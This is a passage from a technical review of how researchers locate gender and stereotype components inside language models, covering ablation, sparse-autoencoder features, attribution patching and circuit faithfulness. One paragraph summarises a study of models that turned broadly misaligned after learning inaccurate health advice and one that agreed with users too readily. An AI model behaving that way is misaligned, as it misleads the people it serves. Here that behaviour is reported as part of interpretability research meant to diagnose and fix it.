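| sister → *female* | nurse → *female* | 71% | 70% |
| nurse → *female* | sister → *female* | 83% | 84% |
| nurse → *she* | nurse → *female* | 37% | 57% |
| nurse → *female* | nurse → *she* | 78% | 94% |

Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled, since each circuit can largely perform the other's task. Some of this overlap may come from the word pairs they used. To score the connections, they replaced both factual and stereotyped feminine subjects with "male", and masculine ones with "woman", or used another gendered noun when the number of tokens did not match. "Sister" and "nurse" were therefore compared with the same explicitly male word, and any component that responds to that word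 could score highly in both searches. Testing pairs such as "nurse" and "carpenter" would show how much of the overlap remains without an explicitly gendered word.

The table also shows that the predicted word can matter more than the distinction between fact and stereotype. In Llama, the circuit for nurse → *she* retains 87% of the performance on sister → *she*, but only 37% on nurse → *female*. On average, circuits for pronouns retain 85% on pronoun tasks and 46% on gender-word tasks. The loss is much smaller in the other direction, where Veloso and Schütze report that circuits for gender words retain 77.2% on gender-word tasks and 72.9% on pronoun tasks. This is probably because the gender-word circuits are larger and contain many of the components needed for pronoun tasks. Their size could also explain why the circuit for nurse → *female* does slightly better on sister → *female* than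 that task's own circuit, which only had to reach 80%.

The researchers found a similar result for neurons, and circuit size cannot explain it because they compared the same number for each task, the 100 neurons that contribute most. In Llama, sister → *she* and nurse → *she* share 70 of these neurons, while nurse → *she* and nurse → *female* share only nine. In Olmo, the figures are 84 and 22. Two researchers studying the stereotype about nurses could therefore report mostly different "gender neurons" if one measured *she* and the other *female*.

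These neuron scores measure how much a neuron raises the probability of the expected word as its activation goes from zero to its usual value, without comparing pairs of prompts. A neuron can therefore score highly by promoting pronouns in general. One of the Olmo neurons shared by all four pronoun tasks promotes *they*, *he* and *she* alike, and another separates *him*, *them* and *her* from *he* and *she*, which is a difference of grammatical case. When the researchers ablated the top five neurons for nurse → *she* in Olmo, the number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next tokens fell from 308 to 130 across all prompts, and verbs replaced many of them. These neurons therefore seem to affect whether the model predicts a pronoun at all, as well as the pronoun's gender.

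### Removing stereotypes and losing facts

Someone who wants to make a model less biased would ablate the neurons behind its stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze tried this by setting the top 10 or 50 neurons for stereotype-based gender words to zero. They tested the result on stereotyped and factual prompts from their own set, and on DiFair, a benchmark of neutral sentences and sentences with a gender cue. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar introduced the benchmark in *DiFair* (2023) because tests of neutrality overlook damage to useful knowledge of gender. The gap in the table is the difference in probability, in percentage points, between the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word. It should be small for neutral sentences and large for those with a cue.

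| Model and neurons ablated | Stereotypical answer preferred | Correct factual answer preferred | Gap, neutral sentences | Gap, sentences with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 78.8% | 100% | 6.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama, 10 | 77.5% | 98.9% | 5.8 | 40.3 |
| Llama, 50 | 52.5% | 89.6% | 2.2 | 15.3 |
| Olmo, none | 77.5% | 98.9% | 9.6 | 48.3 |
| Olmo, 10 | 65.0% | 97.3% | 7.8 | 39.2 |
| Olmo, 50 | 66.3% | 93.4% | 4.8 | 26.7 |

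Ablating 50 neurons in Llama reduces stereotypical answers by 26 points, which would look like a success on a benchmark with only stereotyped prompts. But the same ablation makes the model fail on about one in ten factual prompts, when it failed on none before. In roughly half of these failures the model gives the wrong gender, and in the rest it gives a neutral word.

The problem is clearer on DiFair. In Llama, the ablation shrinks the gap by 66% on neutral sentences, which looks like less bias, but also by 66% on sentences with a gender cue, where the model should have a strong preference. In Olmo, the gap shrinks by 50% on neutral sentences and 45% on sentences with a cue. Removing only stereotypes would have left the gap unchanged on sentences with a cue, but this ablation weakened gender by about the same proportion in both kinds of sentence.

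The fall in stereotypical answers is only partly an improvement. On the stereotyped prompts in Llama, the expected word's share of probability fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the opposite gender's share also fell, from 28.9% to 23.8%. The rest went to the neutral options, *they* and *person*. Many of these prompts are direct questions about gender, such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:", which *person* does not answer.

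Ablating 50 random neurons in Llama changed almost nothing, so the effect is specific to the selected neurons. The researchers also ablated 50 neurons that appear in the list for stereotypes but not in the lists for the other tasks. This changed none of the preferred answers, even though these neurons would be the natural targets for removing bias without damage.

The damage depends on the ablation method. When Veloso and Schütze replaced the activations of the 50 neurons with their averages, stereotypical answers in Llama fell by 10 points and correct factual ones by only 1.1. In Olmo, stereotypical answers fell by 16 points and correct factual ones by 26. Zero-ablation alone may overstate the entanglement in Llama and understate it in Olmo.

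### One pronoun, three explanations

Each of these prompts contains one person and one cue. In longer texts, a model can arrive at a pronoun in several ways, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses examples that distinguish between them. In one, a technician is called *they*, a customer is then called *she*, and the last sentence needs a pronoun for the technician. A model will produce *they* if it tracks which pronoun belongs to whom, *she* if it repeats the latest pronoun, and *he* if it follows the stereotype that technicians are men.

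The researchers built three sets of 14,400 examples, each designed to isolate one of these mechanisms. For each mechanism, they trained a method to find a few directions in the residual stream that change the pronoun as the mechanism predicts when copied from one text into another. They found such directions for all three mechanisms in all six models they searched this way. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for repetition predicted the outcome 99% of the time on the set designed for repetition, compared with 26% for remembering and 14% for stereotypes. The directions for remembering and stereotypes were much harder to tell apart, and tended to succeed and fail on the same sets.

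This overlap supports the entanglement that Veloso and Schütze found, and it comes from a different method and a different kind of fact, a pronoun stated in the text. The paper is weaker evidence of where the mechanisms are, because for one model, OLMo-2-7B, it gives the best layers for remembering, stereotypes and repetition as 14, 14 and 16 in one place and as 8, 6 and 0 in another.

A search that used only "The nurse is nice, isn't" could not have found the components that track a person's pronoun or those that copy the most recent one, because the prompt contains no earlier pronoun.

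### Feminine and masculine contexts in translation

The gender of the example matters as well as the type of cue. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* studied sentences in which a pronoun reveals the gender of a worker, such as a housekeeper who "helped clean the room". English uses the same noun for men and women, but a translator into Italian, French or Spanish usually has to choose a gender, and the article (*il* or *la* in Italian) is normally the first word to show it. The researchers tested three language models that had been further trained for translation.

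To find candidate heads, they measured how strongly each head attends to *he* or *she* while the model writes the article and the noun. They ranked the heads separately for masculine and feminine sentences, using only pairs the model translated correctly in both versions. Then they set the outputs of the top heads to zero, adding one head at a time up to 20, and recorded how often the model switched to the wrong article. The table gives the results at the point where adding more heads began to make little difference. The last column gives the share of masculine translations in a separate test with *they* in place of *he* or *she*.

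| Language and model | Heads ablated | Feminine flipped | Masculine flipped | Masculine with *they* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, TowerInstruct | 4 (0.4%) | 74.3% | 9.5% | 76.3% |
| Italian, GemmaX2 | 12 (1.8%) | 49.6% | 8.2% | 78.1% |
| Italian, TowerPlus | 7 (1.0%) | 27.2% | 0.6% | 89.1% |
| French, TowerInstruct | 5 (0.5%) | 79.1% | 4.3% | 73.3% |
| French, GemmaX2 | 17 (2.5%) | 51.9% | 8.1% | 73.0% |
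| French, TowerPlus | 16 (2.4%) | 27.8% | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| Spanish, TowerInstruct | 6 (0.6%) | 74.7% | 6.2% | 77.7% |
| Spanish, GemmaX2 | 17 (2.5%) | 51.1% | 5.0% | 73.4% |
| Spanish, TowerPlus | 15 (2.2%) | 19.2% | 0.6% | 92.8% |

Ablating up to 20 random heads left the probabilities largely unchanged, so the selected heads, always fewer than 3% of the total, do affect the choice of gender. But if the researchers had tested only masculine sentences, they would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

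The paper interprets the difference as a correction mechanism, in which the model defaults to the masculine and needs the heads to override that default when it reads *she*. The last column fits this explanation. But if the model does default to the masculine, the flip rates cannot establish that the heads carry only feminine information. The heads could carry *he* and *she* equally well, and without them the model would still fall back on the masculine, which is wrong for *she* but happens to be right for *he*. This is the redundant arrangement from the first section, with the default as the second component. The paper also leaves open the possibility that masculine signals take a separate or more distributed route.

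The same column gives a rough idea of how much of the cue the ablation removed. If none of the cue reached the article, feminine sentences should flip to masculine about as often as the model chooses the masculine for *they*. TowerInstruct comes close to this in all three languages. TowerPlus flips only 19 to 28% of sentences, compared with the roughly 90% expected if the cue were fully lost, so most of the information must still reach the article by other routes. The comparison is approximate because the *they* test covers all the sentences, while the ablation covers only those the model had translated correctly.

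Stereotypes also affect the result. With GemmaX2 in French, ablation flipped 71.4% of feminine translations when the profession was stereotypically male and 24.4% when it was stereotypically female. When the stereotype is female, the model can produce the feminine form without relying on the pronoun. A researcher who used mostly nurses and housekeepers would have measured a much smaller effect for the same heads. In TowerPlus, the stereotype made little difference.

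### Gender by layer, without an intervention

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) defined gender more broadly in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*. They studied encoder models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search rather than continuing it. Using Bias in Bios, the source of the biographies in the last section, they asked how easily a probe could recover a person's gender from each layer.

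Their measure counts the bits needed to transmit the gender labels to someone who has the model's activations. The sender divides the biographies into blocks and sends the first n₁ labels at one bit each, as for a coin toss. A probe trained on the blocks sent so far then predicts the next block, and each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. For N biographies the total is

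bits = n₁ − Σ log₂ p

and the compression is N divided by this total. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, but its values only make sense in this form.) In the last layer of BERT-large, a 2018 model from Google, compression was 23.08, which is about 0.04 bits per biography.

In all the models, gender became harder to recover through the middle layers, at one point harder than from the same architecture with random weights. It was easiest to recover in the final layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe this as models first suppressing gender and then amplifying it, and say they have located the layers responsible for encoding it. Because they ablated nothing, their results show where gender can be recovered, but not where the model computes or uses it. The translation study shows that certain heads affect the choice between *il* and *la*, but it cannot show where else gender can be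 recovered.

The two studies also use the term "gender" differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call a layer biased if gender is much easier to extract from it than from the random model. The biographies are full of *he* and *she*, so a layer could meet this definition by encoding pronouns, even if it encoded no stereotypes. Most of this gender information would be what *GKnow* calls factual gender.

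This affects how to judge attempts to remove bias. In BERT-large, further training on text with the gendered words swapped or neutralised lowered the final layer's compression only from 23.08 to 20.34, while training on such text from the start lowered it to 11.98. In the smaller BERT-base, further training with more of the network randomly switched off brought the model slightly closer to neutral on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, but raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar take such results as a sign that the treatments leave the internal bias in place. But if compression mainly reflects pronouns, it should stay high even after a treatment that removes stereotypes and keeps facts.

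### Two genders and twenty names

*GKnow* counts first names as factual gender. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be problematic or inaccurate, and say that they follow common practice. Unlike *sister*, however, *Mary* is not female by definition. Its association with women is statistical, like that of *nurse*, but stronger. Names are strong cues for the models. Olmo gives the expected pronoun a probability of 74 to 80% after a name, but 58 to 68% after a factually gendered noun. The probability may be higher after names because the list consists of 20 common English ones, such as Lisa, Karen, Gary and Sean. Less familiar or unisex names might give quite different results. Names can also be the wrong cue to test. Van Koevering and Field found that the name in a sign-off had no significant effect on the style of responses, although the style of the request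 did.

All the studies that ablated components also treated gender as having two values. Veloso and Schütze did so partly because the models rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns, and they warn that this choice helps to erase non-binary people. Their prompts contribute to this rarity, because 20 of the 41 pronoun templates end in *isn't* or *doesn't*, after which *they* is ungrammatical. The translation study leaves out phrases with the same form for both genders, such as the French *l'artiste*. Trinley and colleagues include singular *they* but not newer pronouns such as *xe*, which are rare in training data and often split into several tokens.

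Leaving out *they* also limits what a researcher can conclude about a component. A head that is active after *she* and inactive after *he* could be detecting either women or anyone the text does not call *he*. Pairs of *he* and *she* sentences cannot distinguish these possibilities. A sentence with *they* can, because only a head that detects anyone not called *he* should be active on it. The translation researchers had such sentences but used them only to measure the models' defaults.

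## Scoring components and deciding which to keep

After choosing the examples, a researcher has to decide what kind of component to score, how to score it, and how high a score a component needs to stay in the circuit. A researcher using sparse autoencoders also has to choose a dictionary. Each decision can add gender components to the result or remove them, even though the model stays the same.

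### Heads, neurons, features or connections

Large components are easier to search than small ones because there are fewer of them. The small GPT-2 has only 144 attention heads, so a researcher can ablate each in turn and measure the effect exactly. But ablating a head removes everything it does, including functions unrelated to gender. Cutting a connection is more selective, because it removes the path from a head to one later neuron and leaves the head's other paths intact. However, there are far more connections than heads, over a million in each of the models that Veloso and Schütze studied.

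Neurons and SAE features lie in between. Marks and colleagues compared the two on subject–verb agreement, where Pythia-70M has to predict the correct verb form, such as *is* or *are*. Fewer than 100 nodes of a feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because the feature circuits also included SAE error terms, each of which can hold the information of many neurons.

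Much of the difference also depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the values that an MLP block writes to the residual stream. The block computes these from an earlier set of values, each the output of its own nonlinear function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and found that circuits of these inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. SAE features still did slightly better, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers also changed the scoring method. About 200 inner neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost completely. These tasks concern grammatical number, but anyone who compares gender neurons with gender features also has to choose which values to count as neurons and how to score them.

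### What the dictionary contains

A search over features can find only those the SAE has learned. *Decoding Dark Matter* shows the effect of this limit on the biography classifier for Pythia-70M. It took general SAEs with 32,768 features each and trained them further on 8 million tokens of text retrieved for its similarity to five of the biographies. The resulting specialised SAEs had 908 features active above a small threshold, compared with 602 in the general ones. With the same cut-off for attribution scores, the specialised SAEs gave a much larger circuit, and the new features included more detectors of gendered pronouns and names.

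The researchers also kept only the first 4,096 features of each general SAE, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many concepts, and then specialised a copy of each smaller SAE. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on balanced data after ablation, without retraining. A gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier does not use gender.

| SAEs | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
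| General, 32,768 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 features | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General, 4,096 features | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Specialised, 4,096 features | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |

With the small general SAEs, the classifier still relied on gender after the ablation, and retraining its head did not help (68.8%). The remaining gender information was probably in the error terms. Specialising the same small SAEs made it possible to ablate most of this information.

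The two rows for the large SAEs are harder to compare. According to the paper, the researchers ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set and chose how many to ablate by testing up to 200. But the figures for the large general SAEs match, to the decimal, those that Marks and colleagues obtained by judging features by hand. If the researchers reused those figures, the two rows differ in selection method as well as dictionary, and the dictionary may not account for the whole 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy. The comparison between the small SAEs doesn't have this problem, because Marks and colleagues never tested them.

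### Estimating effects from gradients

The simplest attribution score, an estimate of the indirect effect (IE), comes from attribution patching:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a at a) × (a′ − a)

The symbols m, a and a′ mean the same as in the exact formula for the indirect effect, and the derivative measures how fast m changes as the activation moves away from a. For a component with several activations, such as a head, the product is a dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once.

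The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from a to a′. The version based on integrated gradients drops this assumption and averages the slope at N points along the way:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σₖ (∂m/∂a at a′ + (k/N)(a − a′)) × (a′ − a), for k = 0, …, N − 1

Suppose the preference for *she*, m, depends on a feature's activation, a, through m = 8a − 4a², a curve that rises steeply from 0 and levels off at a = 1. If the activation is 1, setting it to zero lowers m from 4 to 0, so the true effect is −4. Attribution patching uses only the slope at a = 1, which is 8 − 8a = 0, so it gives an effect of 0. Someone relying on it would discard a feature that accounts for the whole preference. Integrated gradients with N = 10 use slopes that run from 8 down to 0.8 and average 4.4, which gives an effect of −4.4.

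Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and in the early residual stream. These are close to the embedding, whose features mattered a lot in the biography classifier, so a researcher using attribution patching might miss some important gender features. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with N = 10, which was practical because their models were small. The computation required grows with N and with the number of components that depend on one another in sequence.

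Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two situations in which attribution patching misses components. In the first, a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, so the gradient is almost zero even though a full replacement would move the attention elsewhere. They address this by recomputing the attention. In the second, a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, and a small error in either can hide it. They address this by randomly dropping parts of the gradient so that the effects no longer cancel. To find out how much they still miss, they patch random groups of low-scoring components and measure the effect directly.

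Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the size of the error. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of m,

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

In the example above, H is −8 and δ is −1, so the first term is −4, which is the amount the estimate missed. In a real model there is also a remainder. Zhang and Wang show that the error comes mainly from the layers after the component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that causes the error (r = 0.04), so researchers cannot tell from the neuron alone whether its score is reliable. Zhang and Wang suggest dividing the size of the first term by the size of the estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the components with high ratios. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version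 of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang have not measured how much extra curvature an SAE adds, so it is unclear how well the check works for features.

### Correlation and attribution

A researcher can also score a feature by how closely its activation follows gender in the input. This score finds features that gender can be read from, while attribution is used to find features that affect the output. In the invented example below, ten sentences are about women and ten are about men. Each feature is on (1) or off (0), and m is the log probability of *she*. The attribution score is the average estimated effect on m of setting the feature to zero.

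| Feature | On, women | On, men | Correlation with gender | Slope of m | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: female first names | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| B: *she* or *her* earlier in the text | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.6 | −0.80 |
| C: hospital vocabulary | 6 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.2 | −0.60 |
| D: a pronoun is likely next | 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 1.0 | −0.90 |

If the researcher keeps two features, they would select A and B by correlation, but D and B by attribution. A follows gender perfectly, but the model hardly uses it here. D has the largest effect, but it is unrelated to gender and makes any pronoun more likely. Measuring the output as the log probability of *she* minus that of *he* would remove D, since it raises both equally. If the other slopes stayed about the same, the researcher would then select B and C by attribution. The ranking therefore depends on the output measure as well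 as the type of score.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared the two scores on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label after each, such as *Male* or *Female*. The study used 400 names and 41 professions, and the labels covered gender, race and, for professions only, education level. For each task, they selected the 100 SAE features per layer with the highest attribution scores, estimated with integrated gradients, and the 100 with the highest correlations. They then set each group of features to zero and tested the model again.

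A useful ablation would reduce stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. Shan and Mueller measured stereotypes as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution. For gender and race, the reference was an even split; for education, it was US labour statistics.

| Task used to select features | Score | Name accuracy, before → after | Change in profession bias |
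|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names | Attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | −4.4% |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3% → 87.3% | −3.5% |
| Gender of professions | Correlation | 87.3% → 87.6% | +0.6% |
| Race of names | Attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.9% → 94.3% | −23.1% |
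| Race of professions | Correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | +11.1% |
| Education of professions | Attribution | – | +75.5% |
| Education of professions | Correlation | – | −30.7% |

Shan and Mueller conclude that attribution works better for gender and race, and correlation for education. The differences are large for race and education. After the attribution-based ablation for education, the model defaulted to the most common answer. Before the ablation, it gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%. Afterward, it always gave them a bachelor's. The correlation-based ablation spread the answers over more education levels.

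For gender, the difference is tiny. Each profession appeared eight times. If the model gives a profession the same gender every time, the distance from an even split is 1 bit. If one of the eight answers changes, the distance falls to 0.46 bits, a drop of 0.54. The paper reports that drop for *CEO* and *supervisor*, and a drop of 0.59 for *cook*, which fits one changed answer out of seven. Averaged over 41 professions, these three drops account for 0.041 of the 0.042 improvement. The 6.1% reduction therefore probably reflects three changed answers out of about 330, and attribution's lead over correlation amounts to about one answer.

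A second test gives stronger evidence that ablation helps than that one score is better than the other. Shan and Mueller used 240 sentences from Winogender, a set of pronoun puzzles, in which the correct reading contradicts an occupation's gender stereotype. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% when they ablated the features chosen by attribution, to 78.6% with those chosen by correlation, and to 78.3% with only the features chosen by both.

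The results for race depend on the format of the prompt. When the model had to write the label before the word, all the ablations for race lowered name accuracy and increased bias. The attribution-based ablations also made the model's output more irregular, which name accuracy does not measure. They raised the output's perplexity by 30% on average, compared with 4% for the correlation-based ablations.

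Many of the top attribution features for names were active on dates, numbers, program code and technical prose. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to demographic groups. Feature D in the invented table suggests a simpler explanation. Shan and Mueller scored features by their effect on the log probability of the label the model chose, without subtracting that of another label, so any feature that helps the model write a neatly formatted list could score highly. Ablating such features would also make the output less regular, as happened here.

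*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, compares similar scores on a different problem. The researchers studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more broadly. They selected 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one, and another 100 whose attribution scores differed most between the bad model's harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. Then they strengthened or weakened each feature and graded the new answers. More of the attribution-based features changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same was true of a second model, which agreed with users too readily.

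This is good evidence that attribution finds features with an effect, because the researchers checked each feature with a separate intervention. It is weaker evidence about the scores alone, because one selection compared two models and the other compared two sets of answers from a single model. Tiwari and colleagues' earlier study of true and false statements supports the same conclusion, since features that only aligned with a probe rarely changed the model's answer.

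### How far different search methods agree

Vig and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring to the study of gender bias by adapting causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through something else. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated heads and neurons as intermediates, like the aspirin.

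They measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one, and effects as relative changes in this ratio. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio from 0.14 to 13.1, an effect of about 93. If another profession's ratio rose from 0.5 to 13.1, the effect would be about 25. The nurse sentence would then count almost four times as much as the other sentence in an average, compared with 1.4 times as much if the effects were differences in log probability. A ranking of heads by average effect therefore depends heavily on the professions with the strongest stereotypes.

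Vig and colleagues found that some components amplify each other's effects, so scoring each one alone and keeping the best is risky. They also tried a greedy search, which adds one component at a time. This accounts for interactions but requires rescoring all the remaining components after each addition.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, tested whether the search method changes the answer. They looked for the attention heads behind gender bias in the small GPT-2 in three ways:

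- Causal mediation analysis scored each head separately and kept the top ten.
- Automated circuit discovery removed connections one by one as long as performance on the task did not suffer.
- DiffMask+, their own method, learned a weight for every head at once, aiming to change the pronoun as much as possible while changing few heads and little else in the output.

Five heads were in the top ten of all three methods, while three random sets of ten out of 144 would share 0.05 heads on average. This strong agreement counts against the worry that a list of gender components merely reflects the method that produced it. The agreement is partial, though, since four of the ten heads from DiffMask+ were on neither of the other lists.

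All three methods used the same sentences, such as "The nurse said that", and replaced activations with those from the same sentences about a man or a woman. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about other examples. Most of the heads were in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues, who used sentences with two people and an ambiguous pronoun, had found theirs mostly in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the dataset caused this difference. If so, the choice of sentences mattered more than the choice of search method.

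They also trained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, this improved the bias score by 3.5 to 4.8%, depending on the selection method, while training ten random heads made it slightly worse. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model prefers pronouns that fit occupational stereotypes, training the random heads helped more, improving the score by 1.9% compared with 0.9 to 1.4% for the selected heads.

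### Where to draw the line

Turning a ranking of components into a circuit requires a cut-off score. Marks and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1, which left 67 candidates in the biography classifier. They used the same value for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), because they wanted a circuit small enough to annotate by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it left out most of the model's behaviour on the task.

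Which features pass a fixed cut-off also depends on how a researcher combines the scores. Marks and colleagues summed effects over tokens, so a feature with an effect of 0.03 at each *she* would pass the cut-off in biographies that average four uses of the word, but not in those that average three.

Shan and Mueller instead kept the top 100 features in each layer. In most layers, these held 75 to 85% of the total attribution, and another 100 would have added only 5 to 10 percentage points. In the first layer, however, the top 100 held only about 30%, so the cutoff was much stricter there. This rule also selects 100 features from every layer, even if the layer has nothing to do with gender, so the resulting list cannot show that gender is absent from a layer.

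Researchers can also choose the cut-off that gives the best final result. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort photographs of people into 42 professions. CLIP classified 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers compared each head's average output with CLIP's representations of words for gender and for professions. For each of 2,400 combinations of two cut-offs, they ablated the heads that passed. They kept the combination that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy.

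The cut-offs left four of the model's 384 heads, all in the last three layers. Ablating them lowered the overall measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale where 0 means that predictions do not depend on gender. Ablating random heads from the same layers had no effect on average. The four heads therefore probably carry gender information, but the comparison is uneven. Yasser and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same images on which they reported the result, which they acknowledge makes the selection partly circular. The random heads were chosen without any such search. Choosing the cut-offs on one set of images and measuring the effect on another would have avoided the problem.

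One head in the final layer produced most of the effect. For doctors, ablating it alone lowered the bias measure by 0.162, compared with 0.187 for all four heads, and raised the share of female doctors classified correctly from 13% to 26%. For craftsmen, ablating it alone achieved 90% of the combined reduction. These comparisons do not give the head's true share of the effect, because the heads' effects are not additive. For doctors, the four separate reductions sum to 0.246, more than the combined 0.187, so the heads must partly duplicate one another. The other three heads' separate reductions sum to 0.084, but ablating them in addition to the first head lowers the measure by only a further 0.025.

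The dominant head also accounts for little of the model's overall gender bias, since about 95% of the measured bias remained after all four ablations. The researchers also listed this head among those for age, although ablating the age heads barely changed age bias. They describe the head as carrying demographic information not tied to a single attribute.

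## Removing components and judging the circuit that remains

After selecting a set of gender components, a researcher still has to test whether they produce the behaviour. The usual tests remove either the selected components or everything else, then measure how much of the behaviour is left. In both cases, the researcher must replace each removed activation with some value, and the choice of value can determine whether the circuit passes.

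### Three replacement values

In zero ablation, the researcher overwrites the component's activation with zeros and lets the later layers continue from there. In mean ablation, the researcher instead inserts the component's average activation over a reference set of texts. In resampling, the researcher inserts the component's activation on one other text, called the donor. Replacing a head's activation on "The nurse said that" with its activation on "The man said that" is resampling with a hand-picked donor.

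In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small GPT-2 chooses a name to finish a sentence, and attributed this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, the answer is *Mary*. They avoided zero ablation because it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation of earlier ones as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant. If a head always outputs a name, its average output still indicates that a name comes next, but not which name.

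The information that mean ablation removes depends on which sentences are averaged. In the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, one name always appears twice, and the repetition helps the model find the answer. Averaging over the same sentences would have preserved this clue, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. With pronouns, an average over equal numbers of sentences about women and men removes the subject's gender but keeps the information that a pronoun is expected. An average over only sentences about women keeps the gender as well, so ablating a component that encodes only gender would seem to have no effect on sentences about women.

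| Replacement | What the researcher learns | How the model can end up in an unusual state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | what happens without anything the component contributes, including its constant part | a head's output is rarely all zeros, so later layers receive a signal they did not meet in training |
| Mean | what happens without the information that varies across the reference set | the average may never occur: a feature that is 1 after *she* and 0 after *he* has a mean of 0.5 |
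| Resampling | what happens if the component's activation comes from a different text | each activation is realistic, but one head may now indicate a woman and another a man |

Zero is a more natural value for SAE features than for heads, because most features are inactive on most tokens. Even so, setting every feature for female pronouns to zero while the model processes *she* puts it in a state that ordinary text would rarely produce.

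### Taking the circuit out or leaving only the circuit

A researcher can use two matched sentences to test a circuit in four ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes these tests in general form. The versions below use the sentences about the nurse and the man.

| Sentence the model reads | Activations inserted from | Components replaced | Expected result if the circuit is right |
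|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | man | the circuit | the preference for *she* disappears |
| man | nurse | the circuit | a preference for *she* appears |
| nurse | man | everything else | the preference for *she* remains |
| man | nurse | everything else | no preference for *she* appears |

The second and third tests both check whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. In the second, the researcher inserts the nurse activations into the circuit, but their influence can also spread through components outside it. The third is stricter because the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit, so information about the nurse can reach the output only through the circuit.

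The researcher also has to choose whether to remove nodes, such as heads or neurons, or the connections between them. Suppose one head passes the subject's gender to two later heads, one that helps choose a pronoun and one that helps choose an adjective. Ablating the first head affects both later heads, while ablating only its connection to the pronoun head leaves the adjective head's input unchanged. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit in its proposed form, so the test of a circuit defined by its connections should remove connections.

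Miller and colleagues list six choices involved in ablating components, including the size of the components and whether to ablate at every token or only at some. They compared seven earlier studies, including the one by Vig and colleagues on gender bias, and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To put a number on how well a circuit does, Marks and colleagues use

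faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's average score on the task, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. Suppose that after "The nurse said that" the score for *she* over *he* is 2.0 for the full model, 1.4 for the circuit alone, and −0.4 with everything ablated, which slightly favours *he*. Faithfulness is then (1.4 + 0.4) / (2.0 + 0.4) = 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's average score, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. Values above 1 or below 0 are possible.

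The matching test removes the circuit and keeps the rest:

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

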